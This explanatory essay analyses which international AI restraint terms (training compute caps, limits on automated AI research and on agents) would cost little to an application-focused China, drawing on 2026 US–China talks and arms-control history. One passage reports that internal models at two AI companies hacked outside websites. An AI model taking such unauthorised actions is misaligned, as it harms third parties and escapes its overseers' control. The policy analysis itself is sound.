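# Designing AI restraint terms that cost little to a state focused on AI applications

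## The application-focused state and the limits proposed for frontier AI

Restraint terms for artificial intelligence (AI) are clauses of an international agreement under which states would limit the most capable AI systems, because those systems might cause a catastrophe or help someone else cause one. People who propose these terms are concerned about biological weapons made with AI help, large cyberattacks, and systems that escape human control. States want different things from AI, so the same term can burden one signatory much more than another.

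An application-focused state gives priority to putting AI to work in factories, clinics, schools and offices. This spread of a technology into everyday use is usually called diffusion. Some governments and companies care most about being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across all cognitive work, or to superintelligence, which would far exceed humans. China is the main example of an application-focused state. If the description fits, China might be able to accept some limits on the most advanced AI while giving up little that it wants. Whether any of those limits would also stop something dangerous is a separate and harder question.

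### How developers build and run a model

A modern AI system is built around a model, which uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. To train the model, a developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through it and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. The next-word suggestions on a phone keyboard come from the same process on a tiny scale.

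Post-training is any work a developer does on the model after the main training phase. A freshly trained model only continues text, so a bank that wants a help-desk assistant needs the model trained further, first to answer questions and then perhaps on the bank's own past enquiries. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a customer's question. A state focused on applications needs inference constantly and post-training fairly often. It only occasionally needs a very large training run, and may never need one if it can get an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

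Engineers measure computation in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition, so adding up twenty numbers takes nineteen. Training a large modern model takes more than 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by twenty-five zeros. That much computation requires many chips and a lot of electricity, so people who draft limits like to write them in FLOP.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached. The most expensive subscription to a leading chatbot usually runs on one. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, with limited human direction. *China is running multiple AI races*, a commentary from the Brookings think tank, describes a phone from the Chinese companies ByteDance and ZTE with an assistant that operates apps by itself. Phones of this kind can order a meal or book concert tickets while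 the owner does something else.

### Three kinds of limit, and why their weight matters

Proposals for restraint fall into three groups. A training compute cap would forbid training a model with more than a set number of FLOP. Restrictions on AI research automation would limit the use of AI to develop more capable AI, because this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better one with little human work. Limits on autonomous agents would restrict what an agent may do, and for how long, without a person's approval.

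The burden these limits place on a state matters to negotiators because nobody can compel a great power to sign a treaty or stay in one. A term lasts as long as each signatory thinks it is better off with the term than without it. The more a term harms a state's ordinary economy, the more that state will ask for in return, and the more tempted it will be to cheat after signing. Heavy terms also give every ministry with an adoption target a reason to oppose them.

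In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council that September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg interprets the remark as criticism of American export controls on advanced chips, or of any regime that would favour a few top models at the expense of open ones. Governments that share this suspicion will first look for what a safety proposal takes away from them. A draft that clearly leaves hospitals and factories alone gives negotiators an answer to that concern, which will otherwise take up the first year of talks.

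These terms assume that the other state in the negotiation cares more about using AI in places such as hospitals and factories than about developing frontier AI. The evidence that this is true of China is good but mixed.

### China's case for the label

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued AI Plus, a directive on adopting AI in every sector of the economy. The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, describes it as a ten-year plan to integrate AI throughout the economy and society by 2035. Its nearest milestone is 2027, when agents and "intelligent terminals" (devices with AI built in) are supposed to reach 70% penetration across key sectors. The State Council gave no guidance on how to measure penetration.

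The directive is broad and loose on industry and services. Its aims include industrial upgrading, scientific innovation, consumption, welfare and the retraining of workers. The State Council urged firms to become "AI-native" and to sell models and agents as services, and it also wanted agents used in public administration. It did not specify which activities anyone must undertake, and regions and institutions may proceed according to their own "specific conditions". In effect, Beijing told a very large number of officials and managers to find useful applications for AI soon. Plans of this type have a decent record in China. The United States Studies Centre credits Made in China 2025, a 2015 industrial plan, with large gains in electric vehicles, rail equipment and renewable power, and more mixed results in aviation and chips.

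AGI is missing from the list of aims. Johnson (2025) argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* that the directive is in substance an AGI document, but even the passages he quotes from it don't use the term. They concern agents, foundation models for science, and an "intelligent economy".

The 15th Five-Year Plan, approved by China's legislature in March 2026 and running to 2030, continues in the same direction. Jernite, Chen and colleagues find in *China's AI Policies* that it organises AI strategy around domestic capacity in the infrastructure and resources that AI development needs, and around the integration of AI across the economy. The plan binds government bodies throughout the country. Local governments must draw up their own arrangements to carry it out, fiscal and industrial policy must stay consistent with it, and central money goes first to its major projects.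 Brookings notes that the plan also makes "embodied AI" (robots, self-driving cars and other autonomous hardware) a target industry.

Chinese companies' behaviour mostly matches the state's focus on applications. Brookings describes Chinese developers as competing on efficiency, adoption and physical integration, while the four largest American cloud companies have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026 in the hope of reaching AGI. Chinese robotaxi firms are expanding abroad, delivery drones are becoming common in Shenzhen and Shanghai, and several manufacturers are trying to produce humanoid robots in the thousands. Most leading Chinese models are free to download.

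Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, two researchers on AI governance, made the strongest case in The Wire China in 2025, writing that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They reported that most of the influential policy advisers in China doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods a promising but probably inadequate route to it. The top leaders had not made AGI a national priority or target, and there was no sign of a state crash programme like the Manhattan Project. This is the right kind of evidence, because it concerns what the leadership wants and what it funds. But advisers who doubted in 2025 that current methods would get very far may have changed their minds since.

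### The case against it

Some of the most important people in Chinese AI openly aim beyond applications. Wu Yongming (Eddie Wu), the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that "AGI is a certainty" and that the ultimate goal is artificial superintelligence. Brookings names Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, as another exception to the general lack of interest in AGI. These exceptions matter because Alibaba is China's nearest equivalent to the integrated American cloud giants, and DeepSeek's R1, from early 2025, was the first Chinese model that observers widely took for a credible frontier breakthrough. Their ambitions are not state policy, but Beijing would have to enforce any limit on these companies, and they would be the first to complain.

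Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, goes further and argues that the picture of a pragmatic, application-first China is wrong. He says Beijing's strategy has two inseparable parts, diffusion to bring growth and political legitimacy now, and frontier research to open the way to AGI under the state's own control. He traces the frontier research back to 2017, when the State Council's national AI plan listed general AI models and theory among its research aims. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that scientists should venture into the uncharted zones of the field. The city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence in 2020. Municipal measures in 2023 included exploring new paths toward AGI, and Shanghai followed in April 2025 with a programme that divided AGI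 into subfields. That same month Xi urged the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI. In Johnson's reading, AI Plus made these efforts part of national planning four months later.

The local evidence is explicit, since some institutes and budgets have AGI in their names, but even there officials seem to use the term loosely. A 2023 "general artificial intelligence" contest in Inner Mongolia, which Johnson cites, was for applications. It drew more than 120 enterprises and came with a new centre for integrating AI into industry. At the national level, Johnson has to infer. He grants that Xi's 2018 speech did not use the term, and he counts the promotion of agents and general-purpose models as a commitment to "applied AGI". That standard would count a great many governments as pursuing AGI, including several that have never considered it.

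His structural argument is stronger than his reading of the documents. A government that orders every factory to use general-purpose models gains a reason to want better ones. Diffusion can therefore create demand for frontier models even where none existed, and China already has companies that could meet it. Jernite and colleagues counted the organisations that have published an original model of at least 250 billion parameters on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, since the start of 2025. Fifteen were in China and four in the United States. The count leaves out the closed models that the leading American companies rely on, so it does not show that China is ahead, but it does show that a cap on large training runs would affect an existing Chinese industry.

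Brookings thinks China's focus on applications is partly a preference and partly a constraint. Chinese policy pushes companies towards adoption, but American export controls and thinner finances also make it nearly impossible for them to match American firms on computing power. The distinction matters for drafting a treaty because a state that focuses on applications only for lack of chips, rather than by preference, may start training giant models as soon as it gets them. The evidence on chips is mixed. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's top requests in September 2026, though China would want advanced chips for inference in any case. But after Washington relaxed its controls on the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, Beijing restricted imports to protect its own chipmakers, which a government rushing to reach AGI probably would not have done.

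China's focus on applications is therefore a matter of degree, and it may change. The label "application-focused" fairly describes what Chinese policy has put first in 2025 and 2026, but it is not evidence that Beijing has given up on AGI. A term that places little burden on China today could become a heavy one by the end of the Five-Year Plan.

### Where the talks stand

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. After the Beijing summit in May, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Malay Mail, 2026). Trump told reporters that they had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". When asked which guardrails, he replied, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi*,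 2026).

The September summit in Washington produced something more definite. Shortly before it the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, and Bessent said that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that bear on national security. On the morning of the summit Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Hours later Xi stood next to him and spoke of keeping AI "always under human control". The White House fact sheet, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes, announced a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI of every kind, so the title does not mean that the two sides are discussing superintelligence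 in the sense above.)

Both governments confirmed the channel, but CBS News judged in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that the summit had brought no major breakthroughs. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders had reached no formal AI agreement. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

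When the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks, according to the Chinese state news agency's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). But a day later Trump told reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed to work out joint guardrails, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026), though he did not list any.

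Bessent gave the one concrete item in an interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. This agreement is the closest the talks have come to a restraint term. An application-focused state would give up almost nothing by accepting it, because it concerns the military use of AI and doesn't restrict what companies can build.

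As of 5 December 2026, the United States and China have announced no cap on training, no restriction on automated AI research and no limit on civilian agents. The louder public objections have come from Washington, where Trump has told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. A term that places little burden on China does not by itself address those objections. Xi's warmer language is also limited evidence of support, because talk of human control commits Beijing to very little and, as Roytburg notes, lets China present itself as the responsible party. Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also prize AI as a means of competing, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive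 action together".

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes that the Shenzhen meeting left open, and in the same week the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi's next chance to talk is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which Trump says Xi will attend, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). They already have unresolved tariff issues to discuss there.

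## What makes a limit cheap, and when a cheap limit still restrains

The cost of a limit to a state is the gap between what it would do without the limit and what it may do under it. The state itself decides how much that gap matters. A landlocked country loses nothing by renouncing aircraft carriers, however grand the promise sounds, but a modestly worded rule can be ruinous if it forbids something that half of a country's firms do every day.

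Estimating the cost of a limit therefore depends partly on forecasting. Nobody can observe what China would have trained in 2028 without a treaty, so negotiators have to estimate it from present plans or trends, and in AI both go out of date quickly. The definition also leaves out whatever the state gains when its rivals accept the same limit. That gain can be large, but it should be counted separately as a benefit.

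### Four parts of the cost

Lost applications are the products and services that firms, hospitals and ministries would have had without the limit. For a government with adoption targets for agents, a rule that makes agents slower or less useful adds to these losses immediately.

Lost frontier progress is the more capable AI that the state's own developers would have built without the cap. The state has to weight this loss by how likely it thinks the progress is to matter. An official who sees a one-in-twenty chance that the next giant models will change the balance of power counts the loss at a twentieth of what a colleague certain of it would, even if they agree about everything the cap forbids.

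Inspection requires staff and paperwork, but its main burden is that foreign inspectors who check a data centre for forbidden training may also learn which military or commercial projects run there. This burden comes from the checking rather than the ban, so a state that would have obeyed the ban anyway still bears all of it.

A state loses frontier progress when a limit blocks training that developers already intend to do, and it loses freedom to change course when the limit blocks training that they would start only if the government changed its mind. An application-focused state might care a good deal about that freedom, because it may want to be able to race later even though it isn't racing now.

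The cost of a limit to the state is A + pF + I + qL. A is the value of the applications it loses. F is what its planned frontier progress would be worth if that progress turned out to matter, and p is the probability the state gives to that. I is the burden of inspection. L is what the state would lose if it changed course and the limit held it back, and q is the chance that it will want to change course.

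An imaginary state is considering a ban on very large training runs, with inspectors in every big data centre. All the numbers are invented and are in billions of dollars a year.

| Part of the cost | How the state reaches the figure | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost applications | A few products that only a giant model could run | 1 |
| Lost frontier progress | 5% chance that it matters × 100 | 5 |
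| Inspection | 2 for staff and equipment, 20 for exposed secrets | 22 |
| Lost freedom to change course | 10% chance of a change of mind × 40 | 4 |
| Total | | 32 |

Inspection accounts for 22 of this state's total burden of 32, more than twice as much as everything else combined. A perfect exemption for applications, which negotiators would probably spend months on, would reduce the total by 1. If engineers found a way to check the ban by remote measurement, and the inspection burden fell to 4, the total would drop to 14.

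The result depends heavily on how likely the state thinks it is that frontier progress will matter. If it comes to put that chance at 30%, and nothing else changes, the cost of lost frontier progress rises from 5 to 30, the total rises to 57, and inspection is no longer the largest cost. The proportions for a real limit might be very different from those in either version, but a limit can restrict applications very little and still cost the state a lot.

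### The argument for a limit that is both cheap and effective

Every limit faces two tests. The cost test asks what the limit takes from an application-focused state. The constraint test asks what dangerous progress it stops. The hope that some limits pass both rests on a short argument about catastrophic capability, meaning an ability that could cause mass harm directly or help produce a system that could:

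1. The state values applications, and values being first at the frontier much less.
2. Applications do not need the restricted activity.
3. Catastrophic capability does need it.
4. So a limit on that activity is both cheap for the state and effective against catastrophe.

The claim about what the state values would be false if its leaders came to want AGI for its own sake, or if the state was never focused on applications. It could also become false even if the leaders' goals stay the same, because wider use of AI could create demand for frontier models.

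The claim that applications can do without the restricted activity would be false if the best applications came from the newest giant models, or from smaller models copied from them. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, notes in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the American government accuses Chinese laboratories of "distilling" American models, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. If that is how a factory in Chongqing gets a cheap and capable model, the factory depends on a giant training run somewhere, though not in China. A ban that covered both countries would cut off its supply of improvements, while a ban on China alone wouldn't, though China would have other reasons to refuse that.

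The claim that catastrophe needs the restricted activity would be false if a developer could reach the same capability another way, perhaps with better methods and less computation, or by modifying an existing model. Some of the danger may also exist before the limit takes effect. The Center for American Progress recounts that in July 2026 the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked outside websites. A rule against building larger models would not reduce what those models can already do.

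The two claims about the restricted activity are in tension. Both can be true only if useful AI can do without the activity and dangerous AI can't, and general-purpose models make such an activity hard to find. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software for the bank to repair can also find them for a thief to exploit. A drafter has to find an activity, a scale of training or a way of using the model that dangerous AI needs and useful AI doesn't. Whether one exists is an empirical question, and the answer may differ for each type of limit.

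The argument also has a gap: even if all its premises are true, it doesn't follow that the limit is cheap, because they cover applications and frontier progress but don't cover inspection or freedom to change course. The imaginary state in the table satisfies the first two premises almost perfectly and still has a cost of 32. To close the gap, a drafter has to add two nontrivial premises: that outsiders can check the restricted activity without seeing much else, and that the state can leave or renegotiate if its circumstances change.

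### The objection from easy treaties

If a limit is cheap and China signs it readily, that might be bad news. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) agreed with a group of scholars that states mostly obey their treaties, even those without real penalties, but rejected the scholars' conclusion that enforcement therefore matters little. States choose which treaties to sign. If they choose those that require only modest departures from what they were going to do anyway, they will comply well, but we can't learn from their record how they would treat a demanding treaty.

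They compare this to a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. She finds that orchestras with 75% fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes than the others and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She doesn't realize that the orchestras with fewer rehearsals have switched to easier music.

The article defines depth of cooperation as the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties need more enforcement, which the article explains with a model of two states that would each charge a 100% tariff if left alone. They face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both gain if both cut tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the threatened punishment has to grow as well. Threatening two periods without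 cooperation is enough to sustain a 5% cut. The deepest cut that any threat can sustain, including the threat of never cooperating again, is about 37%.

A limit's depth and cost are closely related, because both are measured against what the state would otherwise have done. The objection to cheap limits therefore has force. A limit that is cheap because it requires no change from China is shallow by definition and restrains nobody.

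A limit's depth is how far it changes a state's behaviour, which is different from its cost, or how much the state minds the change. A state might be about to do something quite dangerous for a fairly small gain, such as letting a few laboratories try to automate their own research because nobody in government had thought to stop them. Giving that up would be a real change but a small sacrifice. Downs and colleagues allow for such cases when they concede that states can cooperate deeply without much enforcement if they have less incentive to defect. Inspection adds to a limit's cost without adding to its depth, so the worst treaty is one that forbids only what nobody wanted to do and requires inspections everywhere.

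### The Seabed Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention

The Seabed Treaty of 1971 forbids states to place nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor. Richard Nixon wanted an agreement that would "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start", according to the State Department account in *Seabed Treaty (1971)*. Downs and his co-authors, in the version of their article reprinted in *International Law and International Relations*, quote a report of no deviations over four decades. They explain this compliance by noting that when the superpowers signed, neither had a cost-effective plan for putting major weapons on the seabed or a mission that seemed to need them, and that this has basically remained the case.

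The negotiations over the Seabed Treaty reveal more than the record of compliance with it. In March 1969 the Soviet Union proposed to ban all military uses of the seabed beyond 12 miles from shore and to open every installation there to the other parties. According to the history published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), that would have ruled out submarine surveillance systems on the ocean floor. The American draft in May covered only weapons of mass destruction. Washington said that nobody could verify complete demilitarisation and, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, that such systems were vital to American defence. The final treaty banned only what both sides could do without. It easily passes the cost test, but there is very little evidence that it passes the constraint test.

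It is hard to credit the ban on seabed missiles with preventing their deployment, since there was no sign that anyone would deploy them. The ban may still have been useful as insurance, because someone might have wanted such missiles by 1985.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, went wrong in a different way. Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, partly because his advisers thought germ weapons added little to a country with a nuclear arsenal. The United States therefore gave up little by joining, as with the Seabed Treaty. Soviet leaders still wanted these weapons, so complying would have meant giving up something they valued, and after signing they built an enormous secret programme behind a civilian front. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Moscow blamed tainted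 meat, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992.

So the convention did require a great deal of one signatory, which cheated, and it had no inspection system to catch the cheating. Downs and his co-authors would predict roughly this outcome for a deep treaty without enforcement. The lack of inspectors also helped make the convention so easy to sign. In the invented example above, a drafter who wanted to reduce the burden would remove inspection first, and might end up with something like the Biological Weapons Convention.

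### Slack for one state or for a time

The reply to the objection is that a treaty's depth can differ from party to party. A limit can be slack for one party, requiring nothing it wasn't already doing, and binding for another. A limit on frontier development might change little for an application-focused state but stop an American company in the middle of its main project.

When a state signs a limit it would have kept anyway, it can still change what the other side does. Martin writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that the American laboratories seem to see slowing down as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Governments reason in the same way. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent dismissed a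 pause by saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress. If China was not going to race in any case, it would give up little by promising not to, and the promise would remove Bessent's objection. Downs and his co-authors grant that reassurance about a rival's intentions has value even in shallow treaties.

This is a good reply, but the promise reassures Washington only if Washington can check it, so China would still bear the burden of inspection under a limit that was meant to burden it little. The party that a limit does constrain is also the one with a reason to cheat, as the Soviet Union was in 1972. With AI, that party might well be the United States, and Beijing would then need to inspect American laboratories at least as much as Washington needed to inspect Chinese ones.

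A limit that doesn't constrain a state today can also become binding later. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against nuclear missiles when neither superpower had the technology or the budget for a large system. The Soviet Union had a sparse one around Moscow, and the United States had announced a thin one against a possible Chinese attack or an accidental launch. Over the next two decades the technology improved, and the treaty came to forbid things that the United States would probably have built. *International Law and International Relations* reproduces an argument that a treaty should come under pressure from its most powerful party if it grows deeper while enforcement stays level or weakens, and that by 1996 this had happened. The United States withdrew in 2002, but the treaty had lasted thirty years, which is fairly long for an arms treaty.

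The same sequence would happen much faster with AI. A limit that no Chinese developer would reach this year could bind several of them in two or three. Chinese officials can see this, so when they sign, they will count the later burden as lost freedom to change course, and give it less weight if they doubt the limit will ever bind. Terms that take effect only after a trigger make use of the same doubt.

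A drafter can screen a proposed limit by asking which party would otherwise cross it, and roughly when. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty passes this test because the United States would otherwise have crossed its limits some time after 1980, but nobody could have named such a party for the Seabed Treaty. If no party would ever cross an AI limit even without an agreement, China's willingness to sign it means nothing.

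The history of tanker pollution gives some reason to think that states can enforce a binding limit. Downs and colleagues describe how, from 1954 to 1978, governments tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the legal level. Governments then required separate ballast tanks instead, and compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks cost owners money and took up cargo space. An official can see whether a ship has the tanks, and a port can detain a ship that doesn't, which costs the operator about $20,000 a day. No port can detain a great power, but the lesson about visibility still applies to AI, because a rule about something visible is easier to inspect than a rule about something that happens out of sight.

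### China's own test

China has offered its own test. On 30 August 2026 Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, posted a long attack on Anthropic. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the account often signals official thinking and that the post set conditions for the AI talks due in September. The first was a clear distinction between "genuine security threats" and "mere technological competition", drawn jointly by all the parties. The second was that the United States must prove that its rules apply equally to its own companies.

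The test would allow limits on specific, demonstrable dangers. The post raised the possibility of "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm, as quoted by the Center for American Progress. There is no official list of these capabilities, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* gives a plausible one: help with cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could wreck critical infrastructure. Military AI would probably qualify too. In *中国AI威胁论* ("The China AI threat theory"), a commentary on a state-run website, 谢 (2026) asks whether risk should be judged by how someone uses a technology or by who holds it. If the standard is use, 谢 is ready for states to discuss human control and the danger of misjudgement.

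A list of cheap limits would exclude anything that looks like a device for keeping China behind. Export controls on chips are an obvious case, as is the plan that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published in September, which combined a call to slow AI development with measures meant to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted that line. A week later, a CCTV-affiliated account wrote in *3年13次修改用户隐私协议，Anthropic将全球用户数据交给美情报机构* (2026) that the American companies wanted to slow only the speed at which others catch up. One can discount the rhetoric, but Amodei's own wording gave the suspicion some basis.

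Limits on general capability are the hard cases. A cap on training compute stops a company from building a better product as well as a more dangerous one, so distinguishing threat from competition doesn't settle these cases. Loss of control should count as a threat if anything does, but Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has pointed out that Chinese officials and experts use the term in many different senses. In mid-September China's minister of state security listed six main risks from AI, including one to the security of the political regime, but Beijing still rejected American calls to slow development, according to Rao (2026) in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. Two weeks later, after the summit, the Chinese ambassador in Washington spoke of installing "guardrails and brakes" together, according to *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain'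 around AI* (2026), but he did not specify what the brakes would act on.

China's test and the cost test can give different results. The cost test measures how much a limit would burden China, while the commentary focused more on the limit's purpose and who wrote it. A limit that would barely burden China could still fail China's test if an American official sold it at home as a way to lock in a lead. A limit on bioweapons capability could easily pass China's test but burden China heavily because of what inspectors would see while checking compliance.

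The post went beyond equal treatment in principle and asked Washington to investigate American companies, publish the rules of their systems for identifying users, and submit those systems to outside audit. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met this condition already, since state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits from January 2028. That assessment is generous, because the audits are more than a year away and the federal framework for testing models was still secret when the think tank wrote. Still, the demand is useful to American negotiators, because a government that calls for outside audits of foreign laboratories will find it harder to refuse audits of its own.

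## Caps on training compute and whom they bind

How burdensome a training compute cap is depends almost entirely on the FLOP threshold negotiators choose. A cap at 10^24 FLOP would stop DeepSeek, some of the largest protein models and a South Korean government project, while one at 5 × 10^26 would, as far as outsiders can tell, stop only a few American laboratories.

Caps on training compute use the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run as a proxy for how dangerous the model will be. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) built a full draft treaty around such a cap in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas a developer knows in advance roughly how much computation the training will use.

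### Counting the FLOP

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. During training the computer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. The usual estimate for a training run is therefore:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Many current models send each token through only a small part of the network, and only the parameters active for that token count toward training compute. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. The company trained it on 33 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). At six operations per active parameter per token, the training took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations.

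A developer can make this estimate before training starts, because it has to choose the size of the network and collect the text first. It can also estimate compute from the hardware it expects to have. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model in South Korea's "sovereign AI" programme whose developers expected to have 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips for about 70 days. They calculated how many FLOP the chips would provide and designed the model to fit. If the chips ran at half their peak speed, the budget was between 3.5 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^24 FLOP, depending on the number format.

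The number format matters because chips work faster with shorter numbers. Scher and colleagues count either the raw total of operations or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so a developer gains no allowance by switching to 8-bit arithmetic. An earlier draft treaty, in Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Large training runs now mostly use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so that treaty would need a conversion rule. If the rule converted in proportion to bit length, a developer could do four times as many 8-bit operations as 32-bit ones under the same cap.

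Outsiders have a harder time measuring training compute than developers do. Epoch AI, a research organisation with data on more than 3,700 models, sometimes has to infer a model's training compute from its test scores. For models whose compute it already knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated that DeepSeek-V2 took 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, when the actual figure was 1.0 × 10^24. Under a cap of 10^24, a model at the limit would have appeared to exceed it more than fourfold. A cap therefore depends on the developer's own figures and on someone checking them.

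It also isn't obvious what counts as one training run. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained nine separate teacher models and then used them to train Kimi K3, the single model it released in July 2026. Scher and colleagues define a training run broadly enough to include each of these steps, but they give no rule for adding the steps together, which a developer close to the limit would surely ask for. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that most research computation happens outside the final run, in experiments for example, and a cap on single runs would not restrict nearly all of that computation.

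### The limits in the draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to report it beforehand, show its code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone could train below 10^22 FLOP without permission.

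Models that existed before the agreement would stay in use. Many have open weights, so nobody could recall them. But nobody would be allowed to post-train them with more than 10^23 FLOP. The draft counts any further training of an old model as post-training, so a developer couldn't get around the ban by resuming an earlier training run.

The draft's last limit applies to hardware. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to sit in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

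The hardware limit affects how long it takes to reach the training limits. At best, an H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and about twice as many 8-bit ones. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the peak speed, or roughly 10^15 FLOP a second per chip. At that rate, sixteen chips need about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, to do 10^22 FLOP. The other times in this table are based on the same assumptions.

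| Training run | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^22 FLOP | 7.3 days | 3 hours | 2 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 80 years | 15 months | 5 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1,000 years | 16 years | 2 months |

A developer with an undeclared cluster of the permitted size, 16 H100s, could pass the monitoring threshold in about a week, which Scher and colleagues accept. The developer could not practically reach the ban, which would take about two years. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, partly because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. In nine months, 16 H100s could do about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the ban.

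A cluster of about 130 H100s, which costs around $4 million at 2025 prices, can reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP in three months. Scher and colleagues are right that frontier development needs thousands of chips, but their cap is far below the frontier, and a great many companies and universities could reach it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If all of it could work on one model at the same assumed speed per chip, it would reach the cap in eleven minutes.

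### Why proposals differ by a factor of a thousand

Miotti's proposed treaty would also ban training above 10^24 FLOP, but it would start regulating developers at 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring. States would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban.

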